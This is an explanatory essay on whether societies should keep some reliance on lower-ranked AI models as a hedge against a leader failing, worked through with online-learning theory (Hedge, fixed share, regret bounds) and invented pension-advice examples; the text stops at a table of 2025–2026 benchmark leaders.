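# Should societies keep weight on minority AI models as a hedge against misspecification?

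## The question, and society modelled as a user of expert advice

A society that can choose among several AI models may rely on the one with the best record, or it may hedge by leaving some decisions to models that have done worse so far. Hedging makes decisions slightly worse for as long as the leading model stays the best, but it is meant to limit the damage if that model starts to fail because the assumptions behind choosing it no longer fit the world, a mismatch known as misspecification. Online learning, the branch of machine learning theory that studies repeated decisions with feedback in between, gives exact statements of how much a hedge loses in the first case and how much harm it prevents in the second. Here, a model's *weight* is the share of decisions it makes, and a *minority model* is one with a small weight because its record is worse than the leader's.

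Suppose the households of one country use five AI models for advice on investing their pensions. Model A has given slightly better advice than the other four for ten years. Because neighbours compare results and employers pick defaults, by the tenth year A advises nearly everyone and model B advises 2% of households. A's advice relies on government bonds rising whenever shares fall, as they did throughout the decade. Then inflation returns, shares and bonds fall together, and B gives much better advice than A in the new conditions.

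Until the tenth year, the country loses nothing by having moved to A, because B's advice is worse. After that, it loses the difference between A's results and B's until households notice and switch to B. It loses more if B's developer has closed by then for lack of customers.

The case is invented, but the choice of model does affect people's financial decisions. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes a pension portfolio experiment from spring 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were both frontier models. Two general-purpose models given identical information could offer materially different advice. Participants followed neither recommendation fully, but a substantial part of the difference carried over into their choices.

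### Rounds, losses and regret

*A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) introduces the problem with a gambler who is tired of losing at the races and lets his friends bet for him. Before each race, he divides a fixed sum among them according to how well they have been doing. He wants to finish the season nearly as well off as if he had given everything to the luckiest friend from the start. The friends are usually called *experts*, and an expert can be any source of decisions that someone can score. Here the experts are AI models, and d is the number of models in the pool.

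Each round has the same steps:

1. The society sets weights on the d models. The weights sum to one.
2. The models act, and each model incurs a loss between 0 (as good as possible) and 1 (as bad as possible).
3. The society's own loss is the average of the models' losses, with each model counted in proportion to its weight.
4. The society sees the losses of all d models, including those it hardly used, and sets new weights.

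Freund and Schapire assume nothing about where the losses come from. An adversary may choose them, even after seeing the weights. Much of the theory's appeal for a question about changing conditions is that nobody has to forecast the change.

A society's total loss is hard to judge alone, because every adviser does badly in a bad decade. Researchers in online learning therefore measure *regret*, which is the society's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the single model that, in hindsight, did best over those rounds. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces the idea to a 1951 review by the statistician Leonard Savage. An algorithm succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than T, because its average loss per round then approaches that of the best model.

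The households in the pension case use the simplest rule, follow-the-leader, which puts all weight on the model with the smallest total loss so far. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) shows that the rule's regret is at most the number of times one model overtakes another for the lead. In a stable world, where each model's losses vary at random around a fixed average and one average is lowest, that number is almost surely finite. More cautious algorithms can do noticeably worse there. Anyone arguing for a hedge has to concede that following the leader is close to ideal if conditions never change.

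Follow-the-leader fails badly when the lead keeps changing. If two models alternate between good and bad rounds, it can switch to each model just before that model's bad round, which gives a regret of about T/2. Orabona gives a more general version. If a rule puts all its weight on one model by a predictable method, an adversary can give a loss of 1 to the chosen model and 0 to the other in every round. The rule then loses T, while the better of the two models loses at most T/2. Pension markets are not adversarial in this way, though an attacker who studies whichever model most people use comes closer to it. Spreading the weight across models avoids this failure, as does choosing a model at random with probabilities equal to the weights.

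### The Hedge algorithm

Freund and Schapire's algorithm for spreading the weight is called Hedge. It starts with equal weights, and after each round it multiplies every model's weight by a factor that is smaller the larger the model's loss was. It then rescales the weights to sum to one:

new weight of model i = (old weight of i) × exp(−η × loss of i) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all models)

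The number η is the learning rate. Here is one update for the five pension models, with equal weights at the start and η = 0.5:

| Model | Old weight | Loss | exp(−0.5 × loss) | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.200 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.265 |
| B and C, each | 0.200 | 0.5 | 0.779 | 0.156 | 0.207 |
| D and E, each | 0.200 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.121 | 0.161 |

The five products add up to 0.754, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The society's loss in this round is 0.6. If the losses were the same in the next round, the new weights would reduce the society's loss to about 0.53.

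A higher η makes the weights respond more sharply to the models' past losses. At η = 0, society ignores the models' records, and as η grows without limit, Hedge turns into follow-the-leader, which relies only on the model with the best record so far. At η = 1, Hedge is Bayes' rule if each model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened.

How much can Hedge lose? The proof that de Rooij and colleagues set out has two steps. The first replaces the society's loss in each round with a slightly smaller quantity, the *mix loss*, equal to −(1/η) times the logarithm of the weighted average of exp(−η × loss). Mix losses add up neatly. Over T rounds their total depends only on each model's total loss, and it exceeds the best model's total by at most (ln d)/η. In the second step, a standard inequality due to Hoeffding limits the gap between the true loss and the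 mix loss to η/8 per round. Together these give

regret ≤ (ln d)/η + ηT/8

The first term is the price of starting with no idea which model is best, and a fast response makes it smaller. The second is the price of responding to noise, and a fast response makes it larger. The sum is smallest at η = √(8 ln d / T), where the two terms are equal and the bound becomes

regret ≤ √((T/2) ln d)

For 1,000 rounds and five models, η is about 0.113, each term is about 14, and the bound is about 28. So for any sequence of losses, the society's average loss per round is at most 0.028 above that of the best of the five models. The bound grows slowly as models are added, reaching only 44 with fifty. It also matches the known lower limit on worst-case regret, so a cleverer algorithm could not reduce that regret much further.

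### Why low regret is no comfort when the best model changes

All of this compares the society with the same model in every round. Suppose A has a loss of 0.1 in each of the first 500 rounds and 0.5 in each of the next 500, while B has a loss of 0.5 in each of the first 500 and 0.1 in each of the next 500. The other three models have a loss of 0.5 in every round. Hedge uses an η of 0.113, the value that suits 1,000 rounds.

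| Policy | Loss, rounds 1–500 | Loss, rounds 501–1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A throughout | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| B throughout | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Hedge | about 64 | about 244 | about 308 |
| A, then B from round 501 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A society that never leaves A has zero regret, since no single model did better over the whole period. Hedge has a regret of about 8, below its bound of 28. Both lost about 200 more than a society that switched once, at the right moment. The guarantee holds but is worth very little, because the best fixed model was a poor standard.

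Hedge is slow to adapt in the second half because its weights depend only on total losses. By round 500, B's total loss is 200 higher than A's, so B's weight is less than one in a billion. In a country of fifty million households, a share that small means no household follows B. From round 501, B gains 0.4 per round on A, so it needs all the remaining 500 rounds to draw level. The larger A's early lead, the longer the society keeps relying on A after B starts doing better.

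*The Blessing and the Curse of the Multiplicative Updates* (Warmuth, 2010) describes a trade-off in updates like Hedge's. They work fast because the weight on good options grows exponentially, but they also wipe out the alternatives too quickly, and those alternatives may be needed in the next period. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (Neuteboom, 2020) concludes that regret should be measured from the last time a model's performance changed. Nobody knows in advance when that will be, so an algorithm has to do well over every possible stretch of rounds.

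*Shifting regret* is a stricter standard that compares the society with a sequence of models that may change a limited number of times, such as A and then B. In *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012) call it much harder to minimise than ordinary regret. In *Tracking the Best Expert*, Herbster and Warmuth (1998) showed that simple changes to the older algorithms are enough to meet it. One of these changed algorithms, fixed share, takes a small fraction of each model's weight after each Hedge update and divides the total equally among the models, so no model's weight can fall below a set minimum.

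### The argument in six premises

The case for keeping weight on minority models carries this reasoning over from algorithms to societies. It has six premises:

1. A society's choice among AI models can be scored in repeated rounds.
2. The model that is best now may later do much worse than another.
3. Reliance that follows the past record changes slowly.
4. A guaranteed minimum weight for every model speeds the change at small cost.
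5. Some minority model does well when the leader does badly.
6. Keeping such models costs less than it is expected to save.

If all six hold, the society should keep some weight on minority models even while they perform worse. But the theorems are about algorithms, and describe a single decision-maker who computes weights by a formula, sees every loss and moves weight freely between models. No country works this way, so applying the theorems to societies takes a further argument, which can fail even though every proof is correct.

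The first premise requires people to agree on what counts as a loss, but households near retirement want different things from a pension than households at thirty. It also requires someone to observe the losses of models that few people use. In his foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi contrasts full feedback, where the learner sees the right answer after each prediction, with bandit feedback, where it finds out only whether its own prediction was correct. Hedge needs the losses of every model in the pool. A country where nearly everyone uses A is closer to the bandit case, unless someone keeps testing the other four.

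Even A's losses may go unseen. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a population whose members learn from their own experience and from watching one another. It defines one possible state as "verification collapse", in which people stop checking AI output altogether. The paper's policy implications are explicitly conditional and qualitative, so it isn't evidence that any real population has reached that state. But it does identify a way the first premise could fail just when it matters, because a society that no longer checks its leading model sees no losses it could use to correct its weights.

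Celis, Krafft and Vishnoi (2017), in *A Distributed Learning Dynamics in Social Groups*, give the best reason to think that a crowd behaves something like Hedge even when none of its members keeps a table of weights. In their model, each person looks at the option some randomly chosen other person used last, checks that option's latest result, and is more likely to adopt it if the result was good. Occasionally, a person considers an option picked at random instead. They proved that in an infinitely large crowd the popularity of the options follows a randomised version of the multiplicative update, so popularity reflects past results even though nobody remembers them. This bears on the third premise, that reliance is slow to change, because people who choose by copying cannot copy a model that nobody uses. The occasional random choice keeps the crowd from getting stuck on a bad option, and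 it enters the mathematics in the same way as fixed share's minimum weight.

The result has two limitations, though. Celis and colleagues assume that the quality of each option stays fixed, which is the assumption in doubt here. Their bound for a finite crowd also requires far too many people to be usable for a country. The average regret is at most 6δ, where δ measures how strongly people respond to a good result, and the proof needs a crowd of roughly m^(1/δ²) people for m options. Since regret per round cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only if δ is below one sixth, which takes more than 10^25 people with five options. The result therefore supports only a qualitative similarity between copying crowds and multiplicative updates.

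*Simple Opinion Dynamics for No-Regret Learning* (2023) extends the comparison to a family of rules under which each agent exchanges information with one random neighbour per round. Group regret stays low even with adversarial rewards, provided the number of rounds does not grow too fast relative to the size of the group. With stationary rewards, the whole group reaches consensus on the best option, and the number of rounds this takes grows roughly as the square root of the group's size. Consensus counts as success in that setting, but in the pension country it would mean that B has no users left.

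No theorem about weights can establish the premise that some minority model does well when the leader does badly. If all five pension advisers learned from the same decade of data, they may all fail together, and then switching quickly between them does not help. Researchers can at least measure how often models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 frontier models, reports the share of questions that every model in the pool gets wrong. That share is close to zero on multiple-choice tests and clearly above zero on open-ended mathematics and code. When every model is wrong, choosing a different one cannot help. A minimum weight would also not protect against every kind of misspecification, since the measure used to score the models may itself be wrong.

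The last premise concerns money as much as losses. In the theory, the "small cost" of a minimum weight is only the extra loss from using worse models a little. The theory leaves out the expense of keeping five advisers in business, and it doesn't address who should bear the expense or the losses. A household that stays with B bears all the losses from worse advice in the good years, while everyone benefits from B's survival. This is one reason to doubt that users left to themselves would hold enough minority weight. It is also one strand of the debate about monoculture, the state in which one model makes all decisions of a given kind.

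### What is a round?

Every bound above measures time in rounds, but a round has no obvious equivalent in a society. It could be a single decision, a month or a model generation.

Each round in the theory includes setting new weights, so a month is closer to how organisations behave than a single decision is, since they review suppliers and renew contracts at intervals. Households also do not reconsider their adviser after every answer, or learn straight away whether the answer was good. If each decision were a round, a widely used model would go through millions of rounds in a day, and 1,000 would pass almost at once. A monthly round covers many decisions, which makes each model's loss for that round a fairly reliable average but leaves far fewer chances to change the weights.

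If a round is a model generation, the experts change between rounds. Model B and its successor share a developer and perhaps some training data, but may have little else in common. The theory allows this because an expert can be any source of decisions, including a company that keeps releasing models. The track record is then the company's, and it may be a poor guide to the company's next model.

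A sensible rule is to let the slowest step set the length of a round. A round is complete only when models have acted, someone has observed the losses, and people have had a real chance to change how much they rely on each model. This might take days for a chatbot that drafts emails. It could take years for pension advice, because good and bad advice look alike until markets have moved. The same minimum weight could therefore let society recover quickly in one use of AI but too slowly to matter in another.

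## How a minimum weight on every model speeds recovery after a shift

How long a society takes to leave a failing model depends on how much weight the alternatives had when the failure began. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.2 per round and model B a loss of 0.4 for 1,000 rounds. Then conditions change, and the losses swap for the next 1,000 rounds. The weights start out equal, and the learning rate η is 0.1. A policy that moved everyone from A to B exactly when conditions changed would lose 0.2 per round. A policy's *excess loss* is whatever it loses beyond that.

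### Hedge needs as long to recover as the old record lasted

In each of the first 1,000 rounds, Hedge multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by exp(0.1 × 0.2), which raises it by about 2%. The logarithm of that ratio is easier to follow:

ln(weight of A ÷ weight of B) = η × (total loss of B − total loss of A)

After 1,000 rounds B's total loss is 200 higher, so the log ratio of A's weight to B's is 20 and B's weight is about two in a billion. After the shift, the log ratio falls by 0.02 per round, so the weights take another 1,000 rounds to become equal again. Over those rounds, the recursion gives an excess loss of 193. A society that stayed with A would have had an excess loss of 200, so Hedge reduced the excess loss by 7.

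A faster learning rate does not shorten the wait, because η scales the rise and the fall of the log ratio equally and cancels out:

rounds to even weights = rounds A led × (gap before the shift ÷ gap after it)

If B were better by 0.4 after the shift, the weights would take 500 rounds to become equal. If A had led for 10,000 rounds before the shift, with the original gaps, they would take 10,000 rounds. If rounds are monthly, the 1,000 rounds in the example take 83 years.

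In *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, Bousquet and Warmuth (2002) simulated 20,000 experts over 1,400 rounds, with the best expert changing every 200 rounds. In their words, the ordinary algorithm "gets stuck" with the first good expert it finds. It did as well as possible when that expert was best, and no better than a typical expert the rest of the time.

### What fixed share changes

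Fixed share, the algorithm of Herbster and Warmuth, follows each Hedge update with a sharing step, in which α is the fraction of weight that every model gives up:

next weight of model i = (1 − α) × (weight of i after the Hedge update) + α/d

With two models and α = 0.001, the minimum weight α/d is 0.05%.

In the stable period, B's weight is about 2.5%, much higher than the minimum. Each round, the sharing step adds 0.05 percentage points and the Hedge update removes about 2% of B's current weight, so the two balance when that weight is about 0.05/0.02, or 2.5%. Since B's loss is 0.2 higher than A's, the premium is 0.2 × 2.5%, or about 0.005 per round.

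The size of the gap hardly affects that premium. A worse minority model causes more loss per decision, but Hedge also reduces its weight faster, and the two effects nearly cancel. As long as η times the gap is much larger than α, each minority model adds about α/(dη) to the loss per round, which is 0.005 here.

At the shift, the log ratio is 3.7 under fixed share, against 20 under Hedge. Hedge updates alone would bring 3.7 to zero in 184 rounds, but the sharing step moves weight from A to B for as long as A has more than half, which reduces the time to 152 rounds. B makes 10% of decisions after 50 rounds, about a quarter after 100 and 72% after 200. The excess loss in the 1,000 rounds after the shift is 35, against 193 under Hedge. Fixed share's recovery time stays the same however long A had led, because B's weight stops falling once it reaches 2.5%. After a lead of 10,000 rounds, Hedge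 would need 10,000 rounds to recover and fixed share would still need 152, though the loss from keeping weight on B before the shift would be ten times as large, about 49.

In Bousquet and Warmuth's simulation, fixed share incurred some extra loss at the start of every segment, then returned to the best possible rate of loss, even though the minimum weight on each of the 20,000 experts was only about one in five million. A rough calculation from their settings suggests that a new leader took about 90 of the 200 rounds in its segment to take over.

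### Why each shift costs at most (1/η) ln(d/α)

The example has convenient numbers, but Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any sequence of losses between 0 and 1. Write pᵢ for the weight of model i when it acts in a round, and vᵢ for its weight after the Hedge update but before the sharing step. The same use of Hoeffding's inequality as in the proof for Hedge gives, for every model i in every round,

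society's loss − loss of i ≤ (1/η) ln(vᵢ/pᵢ) + η/8

If society did much worse than model i in some round, i's weight must have grown a lot in that round. A weight cannot exceed 1, so a model that starts with a reasonable weight can beat society by only a limited amount in total.

The proof adds up this inequality against a sequence of models that changes m times in T rounds, such as A and then B. Three kinds of terms appear, besides the η/8 in every round:

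- In the first round every model has weight 1/d, which costs at most (ln d)/η.
- While the comparison stays with one model, the logarithms cancel from each round to the next, except that the sharing step may have reduced the model's weight by a factor of 1 − α. That costs at most (1/η) ln(1/(1 − α)) per round.
- When the comparison moves to a new model, that model has a weight of at least α/d. The cost is at most (1/η) ln(d/α).

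Together they give

shifting regret ≤ (ln d)/η + (m/η) ln(d/α) + ((T − 1 − m)/η) ln(1/(1 − α)) + ηT/8

In the two-model example, the four terms are 6.9, 76.0, 20.0 and 25.0, which add up to a bound of 128. The actual excess loss over the 2,000 rounds is 46, well below that bound. For Hedge, α is zero, so the second term is infinite and there is no guarantee.

The logarithm in the second term matters most for policy because it lets a very small minimum weight provide most of the protection. Reducing the minimum weight tenfold adds only (ln 10)/η, or 23, to the upper bound on the loss from a shift, and cuts the premium to about a tenth.

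With the best η and α for a sequence of k stretches, each with its own best model, the bound becomes roughly

√((kT/2) × (ln d + ln(eT/k)))

In the earlier case of five models, where A led for 500 rounds and B for the next 500, Hedge lost 208 more than the policy that switched once. The formula guarantees that a well-tuned fixed share loses at most 94 more than that policy. With ten stretches of 100 rounds each, the guarantee weakens to 190, or 0.19 per round. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also give a version that is much tighter when the best sequence of models has a small total loss, as in tasks that good models nearly always get right.

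### Short stretches have almost no guarantee

Shifting regret adds up losses over the whole period. A society that has just been through a shift may care more about the next few years, and *adaptive regret* addresses that concern. It is the largest regret, measured against the best single model, over any stretch of at most τ rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that fixed share, with η and α chosen for that τ, keeps it below

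√((τ/2) × ln(e d τ))

With five models the values are:

| Longest stretch, τ | Bound on regret | Bound per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 100 rounds | 19.0 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 rounds | 69.0 | 0.07 |

Losses lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 0.50 per round is very weak. In the two-model example, a society that kept using the wrong model for ten rounds would lose only 2 more than necessary, well under the bound of 5. Over 100 rounds it would lose 20 more than necessary, and the bound of 19 is barely better. The bound is clearly useful only in the last row, where it is 69 and the society's excess loss would be 200.

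This is a serious weakness if a round is a model generation. Ten generations could span many years, and the theorem would guarantee almost nothing about them. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that the bound is optimal up to logarithmic factors, so a better algorithm would not help much. Real shifts may be easier to handle than the worst case, but then the argument for a minimum weight has to rest on evidence about those shifts rather than on the theorem.

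A society may not know how long the next stretch will last. *Adaptive Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions*, a 2019 paper, points out that fixed share's guarantee is weak over short intervals. If society sets η and α for stretches of 1,000 rounds, the bound of 69 also applies to a stretch of ten rounds, where nobody could lose more than ten anyway. *Strongly adaptive* methods, which date from 2015, aim for a bound on every stretch that depends on its length. They typically run many copies of an algorithm over intervals of different lengths and combine the results. This removes the need to guess τ in advance, but ten rounds still provide little information about the models.

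Moving people between models also causes losses, which the bounds so far leave out. *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* (2019) extends the analysis of fixed share to include them. If moving all the weight from one model to another adds a loss of D, the regret with d models, including losses from moving, is at most √(16 D τ ln(dτ)) on any stretch of up to τ rounds. Suppose a complete move adds as much loss as one round of the worst possible advice, so D = 1. With five models and τ = 100, the bound is 99.7 out of a possible 100. For smaller τ, the paper's algorithm does not move any weight. The constants in the proof are generous, but it is still true that when moving weight causes large losses and stretches are short, leaving the weights unchanged may be the best a society can do.

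### Quick recovery requires a minimum weight

Could a cleverer rule recover as fast without keeping weight on poor models? Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, answer this for the mix loss, the logarithmic quantity from the Hedge proof. They allow losses of any size, including infinite ones. If w is the minimum weight, fixed share's worst-case regret over a stretch of τ rounds that begins after the first round is exactly

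ln(1/w) + (τ − 1) × ln(1/(1 − (d − 1)w))

The first term is the loss from having to find the new leader, and the second is the premium. In the worst case, one model fails completely just before the stretch begins and then becomes the only one that works.

Adamskiy and colleagues then prove that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off. Suppose a rule guarantees quick recovery by keeping its regret in any single round to at most φ. An adversary could make any one of the models the only good one in that round, so the rule must give every model a weight of at least exp(−φ). The leader's weight can then be at most 1 − (d − 1) exp(−φ), and the rule incurs extra loss from the missing weight in every round in which the leader is right.

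With five models, raising the minimum weight from 0.02% to 1% lowers the worst-case regret over ten rounds from 8.5 to 5.0, but raises it over 1,000 rounds from 9.3 to 45. So the right minimum depends on how long a new leader is likely to last. Adamskiy and colleagues show that giving up every guarantee on early stretches improves the later ones by at most a constant, so a society also can't get much better protection later by going without it in its early, calm years.

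The paper also explains why fixed share comes up so often. Two natural ways to handle change turn out to be fixed share with a particular schedule of share rates. The first starts a fresh copy of the basic algorithm in every round, with equal weights and no memory, and lets all the copies compete. The second uses "specialists" that make no predictions until some round and then copy one model from there on.

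The proof that a minimum weight is necessary relies on losses that can be infinite. If losses cannot exceed 1, giving a model no weight adds at most 1 to society's loss per round, and a rule without an explicit minimum, such as discounting old losses, may do well.

### Choosing the share rate and the learning rate

Fixed share has two limits. At α = 0 it is Hedge. At α = 1 it resets the weights to 1/d after every round, so past performance has no influence. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, describe fixed share as an interpolation between these two rules. The two-model example shows what happens in between:

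| Share rate α | B's weight just before the shift | Excess loss, rounds 1–1,000 | Rounds from the shift to even weights | Excess loss, rounds 1,001–2,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Hedge) | 2 in a billion | 7.0 | 1,000 | 193.1 | 200.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.25% | 7.4 | 265 | 53.6 | 61.0 |
| 0.001 | 2.5% | 11.4 | 152 | 35.0 | 46.4 |
| 0.01 | 19% | 41.9 | 52 | 46.7 | 88.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 100.0 | 0 | 100.0 | 200.0 |

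The two extremes lose almost the same amount, one because it reacts too slowly and the other because it never learns. A share rate of 0.0001, which leaves B only one decision in 400, avoids most of Hedge's loss. At 0.01, recovery is three times as fast as at 0.001, but the total loss is nearly twice as high because the hedge itself adds a large loss in both periods.

A common recommendation is to set the share rate α to the number of shifts divided by the number of rounds, but nobody knows the number of shifts in advance. Koolen and de Rooij show that the penalty for a wrong α can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If the best rate is 0.001, the penalty over 10,000 rounds can reach about 97 bits of logarithmic loss for a rate ten times too high and about 20 bits for a rate ten times too low. An unsure society should err towards a lower rate, at least if the shifts it fears are no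 worse than those in the model.

A society could also learn the rate from the data, by running fixed share with many values of α and weighting them by their results. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms*, found that this adds no more to the prediction loss than estimating the bias of a coin does. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*, a 2008 paper by Koolen and de Rooij, puts the added loss at no more than one bit plus half the base-2 logarithm of the number of rounds, or under 8 bits for 10,000 rounds. That is small for a computer, but a country that sees one shift in a generation has too little data to learn much about how often shifts happen.

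Another option is to let the share rate fall over time. With a rate of 1/t in round t, nobody has to choose α or know how long the process will run. Adamskiy and colleagues show that the worst-case regret on a stretch of rounds then grows only with the logarithm of the round in which the stretch ends. The rate equals the example's 0.001 at round 1,000 and is a hundred times lower by round 100,000, so this schedule suits a world that becomes steadily more settled and would be a poor choice for anyone who expects AI to make conditions less stable.

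The share rate can also depend on recent losses. Besides fixed share, Herbster and Warmuth introduced variable share, in which a model with low losses gives up little of its weight. When losses cannot exceed 1, variable share's extra loss over the best sequence of models does not depend on the number of rounds. Bousquet and Warmuth suggest a version that runs the sharing step only each time society's accumulated loss reaches 1. Both methods share less weight when results are good, since good results suggest that no shift is under way. This reduces the loss from hedging in calm times, but it depends on someone noticing when the leading model's results get worse.

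The learning rate has a different trade-off, because a low η averages out noise but slows every recovery. Raising η from 0.1 to 0.5 in the example, with α at 0.001, cuts the premium to 0.001 per round, the recovery time to 46 rounds and the excess loss after the shift to 10. This has no drawback in the example only because the losses there are constant, whereas real results vary. The guarantee for stretches of ten rounds requires an η of about 2. At that rate, a single round in which A is completely wrong and B completely right multiplies B's weight relative to A's by more than seven, so society would keep changing its main model because of luck.

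### When an earlier leader comes back

Fixed share divides the shared weight equally, so a model that led for years gets as much of it as one that has never led. But earlier conditions sometimes return. In the pension example, inflation might subside after a decade and make A's advice good again.

Bousquet and Warmuth's algorithm mixes the current weights with those from earlier rounds, giving more influence to recent rounds, whereas fixed share mixes them with equal weights. A former leader therefore keeps more weight than models that never did well, and it recovers faster when the conditions that favored it return. In the simulation with 20,000 experts, three of them took turns in the lead. Fixed share fell behind by about the same amount at every change, while the new method fell behind by less whenever an earlier leader came back. In a longer run, ten experts led for 200 rounds each,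 and the cycle then repeated twice. Fixed share did slightly better in the first cycle, when every leader was new, but worse after that, which shows that the memory still helped after 2,000 rounds.

Giving more weight to models that did well under some earlier conditions reduces the loss incurred in finding the new leader after a shift. Finding one model among 20,000 adds about ln 20,000, or 9.9, to the loss, while finding one among three former leaders adds about 1.1. The reduction is small with five pension models, and the case for the extra weight is much stronger with thousands of specialised models.

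A minimum weight is worse than none when the weights adjust more slowly than conditions change, as one experiment showed. One expert was best for 200 rounds, then another for 50, and the two kept alternating. Fixed share did worse than the ordinary algorithm, which in effect treated the short stretches as noise. Fifty rounds were too few for the second expert to gain enough weight to matter, so the minimum weight hurt performance without any benefit. The new method learned to switch after about five of the short stretches.

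### Does discounting old losses do the same job?

An alternative to a minimum weight is to make old losses count for less than recent ones. In each round, society multiplies every model's accumulated loss by a number γ slightly below 1, adds the new loss, and then sets weights by Hedge's formula.

With γ = 0.995, a loss counts half as much after 138 rounds. In the two-model example, B's weight settles near 1.8%, and the two weights become equal within 138 rounds of the shift. The excess loss is 12.8 before the shift and 34.5 after it, for a total of about 47. That is almost the same as fixed share's 46, although this rule sets no explicit minimum weight.

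It has an implicit one. With discounting, the accumulated gap between two models cannot grow beyond (gap per round)/(1 − γ), so the log ratio stops at 4 in the example. Much depends on the gap, however. The log ratio grows in proportion to it, so B's weight falls exponentially as the gap widens. Suppose A had always been completely right and B completely wrong before the shift:

| Before the shift, with a gap of 1 | Discounting, γ = 0.995 | Fixed share, α = 0.001 |
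|---|---|---|
| B's weight | about 2 in a billion | 0.5% |
| B's users among 50 million households | none | about 260,000 |
| Rounds to even weights, if B is then better by 0.2 | 356 | 178 |

Hedge would need 5,000 rounds to recover in the same case, so discounting is a large improvement. But it recovers half as fast as fixed share when the old leader was far ahead. When two models are close, discounting favors the better one too weakly. With a gap of 0.01, it leaves 45% of decisions with the worse model in the long run, compared with 29% under fixed share.

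The theory points in a similar direction. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that fixed share does well on *discounted regret*, which gives some rounds more importance than others, even though it doesn't use the discounts to set its weights. Its guarantee can hold in every round. An older method that builds the discounts into the weights has a smaller bound, but only for one final round fixed in advance. They add that no useful guarantee exists unless the sum of the discounts grows without limit. With a constant γ of 0.995, the sum never exceeds 200, so society's average discounted regret cannot be brought to zero, however long it keeps learning.

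When a computer program has access to every model's losses, discounting older losses often makes an explicit minimum weight unnecessary. But a society may learn only about the models it uses. If no household has followed B for years, there may be no recent losses to emphasize, and B itself may no longer exist. A minimum weight keeps some people using the model, whereas discounting only changes how people interpret the record. A society could well do both.

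### Splitting users and pooling answers

All the calculations so far assume that society splits its decisions among models, with each household following one adviser and getting that adviser's results.

The alternative is to pool the models, giving each household one answer that combines them all. For some kinds of loss, the combined answer does better than the models do on average. Suppose the right forecast is 0.5, A predicts 0.3 and B predicts 0.7. Each has a squared error of 0.04, so splitting households between them gives an average error of 0.04. Averaging the two forecasts gives 0.5, which has no error.

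Pooling can also reduce the extra error from keeping weight on a less accurate model. If A's forecast is exactly right and B's is off by some amount, giving B a weight of 2.5% moves the pooled forecast by only 2.5% of that amount. The squared error is then 0.025² times B's, which is one fortieth of the 0.025 times B's that splitting gives.

Pooling also improves the regret bounds for some losses, which researchers call *mixable*. Koolen and de Rooij's list of them includes squared error and the logarithmic loss for probability forecasts. For these losses, a suitably pooled answer does at least as well as the mix loss, so the term ηT/8 disappears from the bound and η no longer has to be small. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) shows that, with suitable losses, fixed share's regret against a sequence of m stretches grows in proportion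 to m log(T/m), whereas with splitting it involves the square root of T. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (2024) proves a similar guarantee for every stretch at once, with a share rate that falls over time.

For 1,000 rounds, five models and one shift, the bound for splitting was 94. With squared error and α = 0.001, pooling the forecasts in a simple weighted average gives a bound of about 22. A more complicated method of combining them, developed by the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk, reduces it to under 6. Pooling therefore provides a meaningful guarantee over periods in which splitting guarantees almost nothing.

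Adamskiy and colleagues note that in investment, if each model's loss is the negative logarithm of its return, the mix loss is that of a portfolio divided according to the weights. Suppose A's portfolio halves in a year while B's grows by half. A household with equal amounts in each ends the year where it started. If half of all households had instead put everything into A and the other half everything into B, average wealth would be the same, but the average logarithm of wealth would fall by 0.14, because the first group's loss is larger on a logarithmic scale than the second group's gain. A household that pools advisers by dividing its own savings among them therefore gets a benefit that a country does not get by having different households follow different advisers.

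Koolen and de Rooij also name two losses that are not mixable: absolute error and the loss that counts an answer as right or wrong. Many decisions are of the second kind. A bank approves a loan or refuses it, and cannot average the two. Models can still vote, but whether a vote beats the average model depends on whether they make different mistakes, and no choice of weights can ensure that. Pooling also requires running every model on every question. When decisions cannot be averaged, or consulting all the models would cost too much, only the weaker guarantees for splitting apply.

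## Three ways a leading model can lose its place

In the calculations so far, every shift was a swap between two models that existed from the start. A leading model can also lose its place because a developer releases a better one, or because a government or its own developer cuts off access to it. Keeping a minimum weight on older models helps to a different degree in each case, so the premise that today's best model may later do much worse than another covers three separate claims.

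### Newcomers take the lead every few weeks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark results into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder reports in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* that the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

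Epoch's scores give this sequence from August 2025 to mid-June 2026:

| New leader | Developer | Release | Score | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 28 |
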